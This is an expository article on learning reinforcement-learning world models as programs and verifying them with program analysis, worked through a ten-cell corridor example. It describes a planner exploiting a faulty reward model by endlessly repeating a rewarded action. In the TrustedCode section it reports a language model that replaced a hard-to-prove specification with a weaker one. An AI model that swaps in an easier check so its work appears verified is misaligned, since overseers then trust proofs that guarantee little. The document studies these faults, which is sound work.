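# Program analysis of learned symbolic world models as a route to interpretability in reinforcement learning

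## World models written as programs, and what it means to analyse them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually software, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Its best-known applications are games and robotics. It has also become a standard way to fine-tune large language models (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Most agents store what they have learned in the weights of a neural network, which nobody can read like text. In a smaller group of systems, part of what the agent has learned is a program, written as source code, that takes the current situation and an action and predicts what will happen next and what reward will follow. Such a program is a symbolic world model. Software engineers have spent decades building tools that check programs, and several research groups hope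 to apply those tools to what an agent has learned.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

A reinforcement learning problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent takes an action, and the reward function returns a number that rates the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Real agents often see only part of the state, for instance through a camera image, and what they see is called an observation. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose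 actions.

An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state. The agent seeks a policy that collects the largest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, this total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore favours quicker routes. It also keeps the sum finite when an episode never ends.

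An agent can learn a good policy in two broad ways. A model-free agent adjusts its policy directly from experience. It is typically a network that maps observations to actions, and training makes actions that led to high returns more likely. No component is trained to predict the environment. A model-based agent first uses the steps it has recorded to estimate a world model, which consists of the transition and reward functions. A planner then searches the futures that this model predicts and picks the action with the best predicted return.

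The planner described by Chen and colleagues treats the learned model as accurate. One advantage is that the same model can be used for new tasks without new data. The drawback is that the planner relies on the model's wrong predictions as much as its correct ones, and its search favours plans where a mistake inflates the predicted reward.

### Weights or source code

Many world models in current research are neural networks. A common design compresses each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and trains a second network to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Dreamer, a well-known family of such agents, trains its policy network on sequences of latent states and rewards generated by its world model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so it does not have to query the real environment for every update.

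Finding out what a neural world model has learned takes experiments. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Zhang fitted probes, which are small regression models that predict facts about the game from the network's internal activations. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly, but it explained only 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position and 58% in its vertical position. When Zhang shifted the activations along the direction a probe had found, the network's predictions changed accordingly, which is evidence that the network uses this information. These experiments locate a few variables but don't extract the rule for how the ball bounces from the network's weights.

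In a symbolic world model, the variables have names and the rules are written out. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, define the learning task as inferring an environment's dynamics and representing them "as an executable program". Many papers call the result a code world model, but the name is also used for rather different systems. In *Code World Model* (2026), for example, a coding agent tracks a visual world in code while a video network renders it.

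Hunt (2024), in *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models*, writes that symbolic world models are easier to verify than neural ones, work better with general-purpose planners and need less data. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes learned networks as having high fidelity but low verifiability. It describes programs as verifiable and reusable, but notes that each environment needs a separate one.

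If an agent's learned model of its environment is a program, people can read it and software tools can check it before the agent acts. The checks range from running the code on many inputs to proving that no sequence of actions leads to some forbidden state. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for an ambitious version of this idea, in which the agent refines a predictive model and builds a symbolic abstraction of it at the same time, so that verification can go on while the agent is still learning. Most research on explaining reinforcement learning has not focused on environment models. Among more than 250 papers, Saulières counts 88 that produce a readable policy, the largest group, and puts readable versions of the environment in a separate, smaller category.

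World models written as programs have several origins. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the policy as a program in a small purpose-built language so that people could read it and verification tools could check it. Their main example is a policy for driving a simulated racing car. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, wrote the world model as a program instead. Their approach, theory-based reinforcement learning, draws on the intuitive theories of objects and causes that people use from early childhood. Their agent, EMPA, represents a new video game as object types, collision rules and conditions for winning or losing. Its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of human players' on 79 of 90 games. The method for finding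 such programs comes from program synthesis, the automatic search for code that fits given examples. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, identify the computation this search requires as the common obstacle, which earlier systems addressed by restricting the language to a narrow domain. Large language models made that restriction less necessary because they can write plausible Python directly. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent in which a language model writes the world model and repairs it when it contradicts a recorded step.

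### A corridor with a locked door

In a toy example, a corridor has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and the agent starts in cell 0. A key lies in cell 3, a locked door separates cells 5 and 6, and the goal is cell 9. The agent can move left, move right, pick up the key, or open the door. It can open the door only from cell 5 and only with the key. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Picking up the key gives a reward of 1, but only once. Suppose the agent has learned the following program from recorded episodes.

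```python
def transition(pos, has_key, door_open, action):
    if action == "left" and pos > 0: pos -= 1
    if action == "right" and pos < 9 and (pos != 5 or door_open): pos += 1
    if action == "pick" and pos == 3: has_key = True
    if action == "open" and pos == 5 and has_key: door_open = True
    return pos, has_key, door_open

def reward(pos, has_key, door_open, action, next_pos):
    if next_pos == 9: return 10     # the episode ends here
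    if action == "pick" and pos == 3: return 1
    return 0
```

The first function is the transition model, which is correct. The second is the reward model, which returns 1 for every pick in cell 3, whereas the real corridor gives that reward only for the first. The line is missing the condition `and not has_key`. No training episode contained a second pick, so the program reproduces every recorded step with or without the condition.

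Before reaching the goal, the agent can get into 21 different states, which with four actions makes 84 cases. The reward model is wrong in only two of them, but these are enough to mislead a planner. Both involve a pick in cell 3 with the key already in hand, with the door either closed or open. The intended plan takes 11 actions (three steps right, pick, two steps right, open, four steps right), and its return is about 10 with γ = 0.99. A plan that walks to cell 3 and picks forever has a predicted return of about 97, but its return in the real corridor is 0.97.

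Changing the discount factor does not help, because under this reward model endless picking beats walking to the goal for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. A time limit changes the behaviour but does not remove the error. With 100 steps and no discounting, the best plan under the model is to pick 90 times and reach the goal on the last step.

Someone reading the reward function can catch the mistake by asking what happens on a second pick, but they have to think of that question themselves, because nothing in the code marks the missing condition. A tool can instead check all 84 cases, provided someone has specified what counts as an error, such as a loop of states that yields reward forever.

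Faulty rewards of this kind are plausible. Tang and colleagues require their world model to make some positive reward reachable, so the language model has to invent one before the agent has received any. In their example, the task is to open a door with a key, and the invented reward is for touching the key. That reward gives the agent a goal to explore towards, and later experience should correct it.

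### Whether the program is true, used and understood

We can ask whether such a program is true of the world, whether it describes what the agent uses when it acts, and whether anyone can understand it. These questions are easy to confuse, but a good answer to one does not settle the others.

A program is true of its world if, for every state and action, it returns the next state and reward that the environment would produce. Recorded experience can disprove this but not prove it. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) studied agents that write Python models of unfamiliar puzzle games and replay their past actions through the code. He notes that a match shows only that the code agrees with the observed steps, so it may still be wrong in situations the agents haven't observed. The corridor program would pass any such replay of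 its training episodes. According to *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), once the coded dynamics are exact, the remaining error lies in the specification and in perception. For example, the corridor's transition model can't help a robot whose camera mistakes cell 4 for cell 3.

An agent's high reward is weak evidence that its world model is accurate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a neural world model faithful if predicting the next latent state gives the same result as letting the real environment take a step and encoding the new state, and if different states have different encodings. They tested three leading designs on three simple control tasks and found that none solved a task by modelling its dynamics faithfully. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the models that took images as input drifted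 from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

An agent can do well with a poor world model if it doesn't rely on the model to choose its actions. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents that learn neural world models, froze each model, and trained a new policy entirely inside it. They then tested the new policy in real Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. STORM's average score fell from 18.7 with the original policy to −21.0 with the new one, and Simulus's fell from 20.8 to −11.6. Each agent had only one training run, but the pattern held in at least 22 of 26 Atari games for each of the four agents they tested more widely. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may serve mainly as a source of extra practice data close to what the policy already does, and their follow-up test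 partly supports this. Someone who studied such a model, even in perfectly legible form, could therefore misunderstand how the agent plays.

For the corridor, the answer depends on how the agent chooses actions. If a planner calls `transition` and `reward` for every choice, the program is part of the mechanism, and correcting the faulty line changes the behaviour. If a neural policy chooses the actions and someone wrote the program afterwards to describe it, we need separate evidence linking the program to the policy.

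Some designs fall in between. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a language-model agent that is prompted to test its plans in its Python model but can also act directly in the game without doing so. Rodionov's later comparison included a variant that was not required to maintain such a program. At the highest effort setting, with the strongest language model, this variant finished every level of the 25 public games in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, although the variant with replay checks scored higher. An agent's success is therefore poor evidence that it relied on a program in its workspace.

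How easily a program can be understood depends on the reader as well as the code. A ten-line model of a corridor is easy to follow, but the world models that Tang and colleagues generated can exceed 250 lines. *PoE-World* (2025) models Atari games by probabilistically combining the predictions of many small programs, so no single program gives the overall prediction. Short programs can also be hard to understand. The acceleration policy that Verma and colleagues obtained for their racing car is a single if-then-else expression that uses two of the 29 available sensors, but its behaviour depends on coefficients such as 3.97 and 48.79. A reader can calculate the policy's output without learning why those values work.

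Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, regard the lack of agreed definitions as the field's biggest problem. They mention simulatability, the time a person needs to work out a model's output, as one candidate measure. For the corridor's reward function this takes a few seconds, but a reader could compute every output correctly and still not notice that a condition is missing.

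## What program analysis can prove about a model, and the form the model must have

Program analysis means automated methods that establish facts about a program's behaviour from its text, its runs, or both. Replaying recorded episodes is a weak form, and stronger methods cover every input at once. These stronger methods need a specification, a precise statement of what the program should or should not do, which a person usually has to supply. Two specifications are enough for the corridor: the door is open only if the agent holds the key, and no loop of states gives reward forever.

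### Which variables can affect the reward

For each value in a program, dependency analysis traces the variables used to compute it and the conditions that determined which lines ran. The value `reward` returns depends on `next_pos`, `action` and `pos`. The function also receives `has_key` and `door_open`, but no line reads them. This is enough to expose the faulty line, because a function that gives the key reward only once has to read some record that the reward was already given, and the only such record in the corridor is `has_key`.

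The trace can continue into `transition`, where `next_pos` depends on `door_open` because a step right from cell 5 succeeds only if the door is open. Over several steps, `door_open` depends on `has_key`, so every variable can affect some later reward. The method tends to list too many variables. For example, it lists `door_open` as a possible influence on the very next reward, although the door matters only in cell 5 and a step from there to cell 6 gives no reward. The analysis therefore proves only that variables missing from the list have no influence.

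Checkers use the same information to discard code. The verification tool Symbiotic starts by removing the parts of a program that don't affect the property being checked. This helps most with programs that contain a lot of irrelevant code, as Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) note in *ESBMC*, a survey of a competing tool whose lead developer is Cordeiro.

### Paths and their conditions

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of numbers. For each path through the code, it keeps an expression for every variable and a formula that collects the branch conditions encountered so far (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016, *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*). At an `if`, it splits the path in two and adds the condition to one formula and its negation to the other.

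The unknowns in one step of the corridor are the position p, the key k, the door d and the action a. The `transition` function has four `if` lines, which give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and `reward` can end in three ways, so there are 48 paths through the code. Most of them can't be taken because their conditions contradict each other, for instance by requiring the action to be both "left" and "pick". The episode ends in cell 9, so p is between 0 and 8, and only six paths remain.

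| Condition | What changes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a is "left", p > 0 | p falls by 1 | 0 |
| a is "right", p = 8 | p becomes 9 | 10 |
| a is "right", p < 8, and either p ≠ 5 or d is true | p rises by 1 | 0 |
| a is "pick", p = 3 | k becomes true | 1 |
| a is "open", p = 5, k is true | d becomes true | 0 |
| none of the above | nothing | 0 |

An SMT solver decides whether any values make a logical formula true and, if so, returns an example. We can use it to eliminate the impossible paths and to check properties of those that remain. To find out whether a pick can earn reward when the agent already has the key, we add "k is true" to the fourth condition. The solver returns an example with p = 3, k true and d false. If we repair the reward function by adding `and not has_key`, the formula requires k to be both true and false. The solver then finds no solution, which proves that this cannot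 happen for any input.

Symbolic execution's advantage over testing grows as the conditions that trigger a bug get narrower. Baldoni and colleagues give a short function with two inputs, each of which can take 2³² values. It fails only when 2(a + b) − 4 = 0, a ≠ 0 and b = 0. Random tests would almost never meet these conditions, but a solver returns inputs that do, a = 2 and b = 0. They also report that symbolic execution found nearly 30% of the bugs revealed by file fuzzing (testing with altered input files) during the development of Windows 7.

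A solver that checks only a single step may allow a state the agent can never reach, because whether the agent can reach it depends on all the earlier steps. For example, if we ask whether the agent can stand in cell 7 with the door closed, the solver returns yes because nothing in the code for one step forbids it.

### Bounds that hold in every run

Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values, and in its simplest form each number becomes an interval. For the corridor, it starts with the position in [0, 0] and both the key and the door at "false". After one round the position lies in [0, 1]. After four rounds it lies in [0, 4], and the key may be true or false. From round six the door may also be true or false. The position reaches [0, 9] in round ten, where the condition `pos < 9` blocks further growth. Since another round would add nothing to these sets, they cover runs of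 any length. The position therefore never leaves the corridor, and every reward lies between 0 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, no plan can have a predicted return above 10/(1 − 0.95) = 200.

These bounds are correct but loose. The best plan under the faulty model has a predicted return of about 17, well below the upper bound of 200. The analysis also treats the variables separately, so it allows all 40 combinations of position, key and door. These include an open door without a key, so the analysis can't prove the specification about the door.

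*A minimalistic look at widening operators* (2009) explains that to prove bad states are unreachable, one computes a superset of the reachable states and checks that it contains no bad ones. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the program may reach them or the approximation may have added them. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes finer abstractions, such as polyhedra, which track linear relations between variables but require more computation. For the corridor, tracking the key and the door as a pair would be enough.

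For some programs, the analysis never settles. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) uses a loop that adds 1 to x forever, for which the intervals grow from [0, 1] to [0, 2] to [0, 3] and so on. The usual remedy is widening, which sets a bound to infinity if it keeps moving, as *Structural abstract interpretation, A formal study using Coq* (2008) describes. The result, x ≥ 0, is still true of every run, but widening can lose precision. In the corridor, widening after the first round would set the position's upper bound to infinity, and later rounds would keep it there because some actions leave the position unchanged.

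### Every reachable state

Model checking searches all the states that a model can reach and decides whether a property holds in them, giving a counterexample if it doesn't. The corridor has 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations of position, key and door. Starting from cell 0 with no key and a closed door, the search adds every state that is one action away, then every state two actions away, and continues until it finds no new states. It stops after twelve actions with 22 states. In six of them the agent has no key and is in cells 0 to 5. In another six it has the key and the door is still closed. In the remaining ten the door is open and the agent can be in any cell.

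None of the 22 states the program can reach has an open door and no key, so "door open implies key held" is an invariant, a statement that is true in every reachable state.

A shorter proof needs no search. The statement is true at the start, because the door is closed. The only line that opens the door requires the key, and no line takes the key away, so every step from a state where the statement is true leads to another such state. One solver query can confirm this, and the same argument would work for a corridor with a million cells.

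Some true statements don't pass this test so easily. "An agent beyond cell 5 holds the key" is true in all 22 states. It is also true when the agent is in cell 5 with the door open and no key, since the agent is not beyond cell 5, but one step to the right makes it false. Although the agent can never be in that situation, the single-step argument doesn't exclude it.

k-induction, which assumes that the statement has held for k steps in a row, often helps with such proofs. It doesn't help here because the agent could spend any number of steps picking in cell 5, where picking does nothing. Adding the invariant about the door excludes the state that blocks the proof and completes it. Dantas and colleagues describe the need for such helper statements as a major challenge for k-induction. Their tool generates some of them automatically using interval analysis, which raised the number of programs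 it proved correct by up to 7%.

When the full search takes too much computation, bounded model checking checks only the first k steps. It writes out k copies of the model's step, adds the negation of the property, and passes the formula to a solver. A bound of five is enough to find the second rewarded pick, which takes three steps right followed by two picks. But a bound of ten would miss any fault at the goal, which is eleven actions from the start.

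### The reward loop in numbers

A model checker can find endless rewards by sorting the 22 states into groups, where the agent can travel back and forth between any two states in the same group. The corridor has four groups: no key, key with the door closed, door open, and the goal. The agent cannot return to a group it has left, so it can collect a reward for moving between groups only once. The first pick and the final step to the goal both move the agent between groups. The two rewarded actions that the reward model gets wrong stay inside a group, so the agent can repeat them and collect their rewards endlessly.

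Suppose the agent stands in cell 3 without the key and the discount factor is 0.95. According to the learned model, picking forever is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

The alternative is to pick once and walk to the goal. This takes seven more actions (two steps right, open, four steps right), so it is worth

1 + 10 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 7.98.

A good planner would therefore loop, as it would with the earlier discount factor of 0.99. Walking to the goal would be better than looping only if the goal's reward exceeded 27.2.

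Restoring the missing condition removes both loops, and the checker can then prove that no others remain. A loop of rewards is a fault only in some tasks. A robot that delivers parcels all day should earn reward repeatedly, so this specification would be wrong for its model.

### Random transitions

When transitions are random, probabilistic model checking computes how likely an event is, or how much reward to expect, over all possible runs. Suppose the corridor's lock is unreliable. Each attempt to open it succeeds with probability 0.7, does nothing with probability 0.2, and jams the lock for good with probability 0.1. Let x be the probability that an agent at the door, with the key, gets it open if it keeps trying. A harmless failure puts the agent back where it was, so

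x = 0.7 + 0.2x, which gives x = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

If the agent has only two attempts, the probability is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. For a larger model, the checker sets up one such equation per state and solves them together. Where the agent has a choice, the equation takes the largest value over the available actions, which gives the highest probability any policy can achieve. Taking the smallest value gives the worst case, which is 0 here because an agent may never try the door.

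*Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) reviews 25 years of applications, most of which rely on general tools such as PRISM and Storm. One project analysed the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10¹⁰ states, which was possible because the models were highly regular. In another, mobile robots in offices and care homes ran model checking repeatedly as part of their control software, while their maps of the building changed. When a model is too large, statistical model checking estimates the answer from simulated runs and gives a measure of the estimate's accuracy. It suits models without nondeterministic choices and questions about a limited period.

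An exact answer still depends on the probabilities in the model, which in a learned model are estimates from data. If the chance of a jam could be from 0.05 to 0.15, and the chance of a harmless failure is still 0.2, the answer ranges from about 0.81 to 0.94. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a class of models that include this kind of uncertainty in the calculation.

A check also covers only the model it was run on. In 2005, two researchers conjectured which starting positions make a certain randomised algorithm slowest. Model checking supported the conjecture for the models checked, but a general proof took more than ten further years.

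### Two programs that fit the same data

Equivalence checking asks whether two programs ever give different outputs. Suppose a second training run produces the corridor's reward function with the condition `and not has_key`. Both versions reproduce every recorded step. A solver that looks for an input where they differ returns a pick in cell 3 with the key in hand, for which one version returns 1 and the other 0. That input is also a useful experiment, since a single second pick in the real corridor would settle which version is right. (Two reward functions can differ in their numbers and still favour the same behaviour, so a difference isn't always a fault.)

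Some differences between models don't matter because they occur only in states the agent can't reach. The `transition` function stops an agent from walking right through a closed door, but not from walking left through it. A stricter version would block both. A solver finds that the two versions differ when the agent is in cell 6, the door is closed, and the action is "left". But no agent can be in cell 6 with the door closed. If we add that invariant to the query, the solver proves that the two versions agree. No experiment in the corridor could tell them apart, and neither version would mislead a planner that starts from cell 0.

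Programs that agree on the data can cause harm when they differ in states the agent can reach. A proof about a program does not rule this out, because only the data link the program to the world. For example, we could prove that the faulty reward function always returns 0, 1 or 10, and the function would still be wrong. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* distinguishes the world model from the true environment for this reason. If the model is a readable program, we can check its coherence directly, but it may still differ from the environment.

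A dataset of N independent episodes misses an important rule with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, where r is the probability that a single episode shows the rule at work. For example, if 5% of episodes in the corridor contained a second pick, 50 episodes would all lack one with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) built a board game in which a tiebreak rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without this rule could reproduce every sampled step and was right about at least 98% of the states its planner examined. Over 4,800 games, a planner with a hand-built equivalent of that program scored 0.404 per game, while a planner with the full rules scored 0.495.

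More random data is an inefficient remedy, because the planner's search leads to situations that random play seldom reaches. In another game that Aguilar Martín designed to expose the problem, 2,000 games of random play revealed no error in a faulty program. Replacing one of them with a game played by a trusted planner was enough to reveal the error. This requires a planner that already plays well, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have.

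Even data that contain the rule may not determine it. In a follow-up on continuous motion, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied an object moving on a plane with a round patch. A move that would land inside the patch leaves the object where it was, so the only data about the patch are failed attempts to enter it. He worked out which shapes fitted each of the 20 datasets with the widest coverage. When he assumed that the patch was a circle, every circle that fitted was close to the true one in 18 of the datasets. Without that assumption, the polygon around the observed contacts fitted just as well in all 20. What the data establish therefore depends on which programs the learner considers.

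*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* points to methods that learn a model together with a measure of its error. This measure is the right kind of addition to a proof about the model, because it makes explicit how closely the model matches the world. But an error estimated from samples can be small even when the model misses a rare rule, as the board game shows.

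### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

Proofs about the program itself also have limits. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. This applies to whether a program ever returns a negative reward and whether it always finishes.

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) starts with one program that has the property and one that lacks it. It then takes any polynomial with integer coefficients, such as x² − y² − z² − 1, and builds two new programs. Both try every combination of natural numbers in turn until one makes the polynomial zero. If the search succeeds, the first new program then behaves like the program with the property, and the second like the one without it. If the polynomial has no solution, both search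 forever and behave identically. An algorithm that decided the property would give different answers for the two new programs exactly when a solution exists. It would therefore decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a single method that is always right about all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program or a tool that sometimes returns "unknown", and it doesn't apply to restricted classes of programs. Brossard notes that exhaustive enumeration decides any property of a program's behaviour if the program always stops within a fixed number of steps and has a limited number of states. The corridor program, with 40 states and four actions, easily meets both conditions.

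Code without loops always finishes, which removes much of the difficulty, but undecidability can still arise in two ways. First, if the numbers have no upper limit, a single line can test whether a polynomial is zero, and deciding whether any input passes that test is the undecidable problem from Brossard's proof. Second, the agent runs the step function repeatedly, which is itself a loop. If some variable can grow without limit, a few lines of loop-free code can simulate any computer, one step at a time. No algorithm can then answer every question about which states are reachable, even though questions about a single step may be easy. Both problems disappear if every variable has a fixed, finite range.

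### Obstacles in practice

A finite model can still be too large to analyze. Each on/off variable doubles the number of states, so adding 30 switches to the corridor turns 40 states into about 43 billion. This is called state explosion. Symbolic execution has a similar problem with paths. As *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) explains, three independent conditions give eight paths, and a loop with an unknown number of repetitions can give infinitely many, so tools usually stop after a set number of repetitions.

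Nonlinear arithmetic is another obstacle. According to Baldoni and colleagues, solvers can handle complex combinations of constraints over hundreds of variables but have difficulty when variables are multiplied together. Models of physical systems contain many such products, as well as sines and exponentials, which are even harder to handle.

Computers also round decimal numbers, so a proof about exact numbers may fail for the code that runs. In Python, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, so a rule that ends the episode when the total is exactly 1.0 would never apply. Solvers can reason about rounded arithmetic, but this takes a lot of computation. Dantas and colleagues write that translating a single 64-bit addition into plain logic takes thousands of clauses, and they recommend solvers with built-in support for such numbers.

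A loop inside the model needs its own invariant, which must be true before the loop, stay true after each round, and imply the desired result when the loop ends. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the goal is to prove that x never equals 700. In every round x > 0, but this is too weak to prove the goal. It is also true that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, which proves the goal because 700 leaves remainder 0.

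No algorithm finds suitable invariants in all cases, so Wei and colleagues had nine language models propose them and a conventional verifier check each proposal. A wrong proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof. On 866 programs, the best model's proposals helped the verifier solve 21 that it had not solved alone within 60 seconds. With a 500-second limit, the gain was only one program, so the main benefit was speed.

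Most learned symbolic world models are written in Python, which is awkward to analyze because a variable's type can change during a run, while solvers require types to be fixed beforehand. *ESBMC-Python* (Farias, de Lima Filho and colleagues, 2024) presents a checker that infers the missing types and then translates the code into formulas. The checker found a real fault in the specification of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

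Translation by language model is less settled. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models translate short Python programs into TLA+, a language for model checking. They first rewrote or removed programs with classes, recursion, most libraries and several other features, which left 400 of 683. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-V3, produced a translation that ran without failures for 66% of these within three attempts. Newer models would probably do better, but a translation that runs may still differ from the original program, and any proof would then apply to the translation rather than the original.

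Danial and Khan (2026), in *TrustedCode*, had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into a language for proofs. Functions with only `if` branches took 1.5 attempts on average, those with `for` loops took four, and those with `while` loops took 5.5, with one failure. Ten functions are too few for firm conclusions, but the order matches the theory and is encouraging for world models that resemble the corridor. However, the language model also wrote the specifications, and when a demanding one was too hard to prove, it substituted a simpler one. A verified function may therefore satisfy only a specification that guarantees very little, so somebody has to read what the tool proved.

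The hardest obstacle is a call to a neural network inside the program, for example to decide from a camera image whether the door is open. A checker can assume that the network may return anything, which keeps its conclusions valid but makes them weaker. It could still prove that the position lies between 0 and 9, but not that the agent never tries to walk through a closed door. Alternatively, the checker can run the network on concrete inputs and record the results, as many symbolic execution tools do with external code, but it may then miss some paths through the program.

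Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, propose a way to analyse ordinary software when the source code of some components is unavailable. Language models would gather evidence from documentation and security notices and grade it as weak or strong. Mitchell and Wang have not yet tested the idea, and it would produce a documented judgement, not a proof.

### What each form of model allows

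The language a world model is written in therefore determines much of what one can prove about it.

A differential equation describes continuous change, and analysis can often bound its solutions. In one of Aguilar Martín's test environments, a cart has velocity v and receives a push a between −1 and 1. Every tenth of a second, the program replaces v with v + 0.1 × (3a − 0.3v), which equals 0.97v + 0.3a. If v is between −10 and 10, the new value is too, because 0.97 × 10 + 0.3 = 10. So a cart that starts at rest never exceeds a speed of 10, apart from rounding errors. Analysis gets harder when the equations switch, as when the cart hits a wall and stops. With enough such switches, a system of equations can simulate a computer, and reachability becomes undecidable.

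A neural network is also a program. If it consists of weighted sums and simple thresholds, a solver can in principle decide questions about its output, although the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of thresholds. Specifying the property to prove is harder. "Door open implies key held" is easy to state for a program with variables called `door_open` and `has_key`. In a network whose state is a list of unlabelled numbers, someone must first work out which combination of numbers represents the door, and if that interpretation is wrong, the proof does not establish the intended property.

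| Form of the model | Single steps (symbolic execution, equivalence checking) | Bounds (abstract interpretation) | All reachable states (model checking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite rules | Always decidable | Always available, sometimes loose | Always decidable, if the number of states is manageable |
| Loop-free code | Decidable if numbers have a fixed range or the arithmetic is linear | Always available, sometimes loose | Decidable if the states are finite; otherwise needs an invariant or a step limit |
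| General Python | Up to a set number of loop rounds, for code whose types a tool can infer | For the features a tool supports | No general method; a bounded search can still find faults |
| Probabilistic programs | Exact probabilities for simple discrete choices | Upper and lower limits on probabilities | Computable for finite models; otherwise estimates from simulation |
| Differential equations | Decidable for some classes, such as a linear update over a fixed time step | Usually over a limited period | Undecidable in general if the equations switch |
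| Neural networks | Decidable for simple thresholds, but slow for large networks | Available, and looser with each layer | In practice, a few steps ahead |

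## Theory of what a world model reveals about its agent

A proof about a world model is informative about the agent only to the extent that the model governs the agent's actions. The model governs them most closely when a planner chooses every action and the model is its only source of predictions.

Suppose the corridor's planner tries every sequence of up to H actions, adds up the predicted discounted rewards for each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. It breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. The program, H, the discount factor and the tie-breaking order then determine the agent's action in all 21 states, so anyone can work out these actions without running the agent.

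The program alone is not enough to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the agent uses the repaired reward function, which rewards picking up the key only once, and the earlier discount factor of 0.99. Once the agent has the key, the goal is seven actions away. With H = 6, the agent picks up the key but then finds no further reward within reach, so all four actions tie. If it breaks ties by choosing "left", it walks back to cell 0 and stays there forever. With H = 7, it reaches the goal. The program is correct in both cases, and someone who read only the program would expect the agent to reach the goal in both.

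In large environments a planner cannot try every action sequence, so it usually looks a few steps ahead and then adds a value estimate, a learned guess at the remaining return. A corridor planner that looked one step ahead would walk left if its estimate for cell 0 were too high, even if the program were accurate. The estimate typically comes from a neural network, so an analysis of the program does not cover it.

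### Models that predict only value

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, depends heavily on such estimates. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes its three networks. The first turns an observation, such as a Go board, into a hidden (or latent) state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and gives each action a probability, called the policy prior, which steers the search towards promising moves. The search ran 800 simulations per decision in board games and 50 in Atari games.

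Training adjusts all three networks together to predict rewards, values and the moves chosen by the search over five steps. It does not push the hidden state to resemble the real board, and that state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". In Go, search with the learned model still matched search with the real rules, even with about 100 times the search time used in training. In Atari games, MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which leaves the choice of move to the policy prior, so even a perfect description of the second network would not explain that choice.

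Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory of such models. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman operator computes

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

which is the expected reward of one step plus the discounted v of the state it leads to. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same results for all of them. Suppose an action always leads to a state worth 5, but the model predicts equal chances of a state worth 0 and a state worth 10. Both average 5, so a planner working with these values behaves the same either way. A model checker would report a 50% chance of ending in the worthless state, when the real chance is zero.

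More policies and functions rule out more wrong models. In an environment with S states, A actions and known rewards, A suitably different policies and S independent functions are enough to identify the true transition probabilities.

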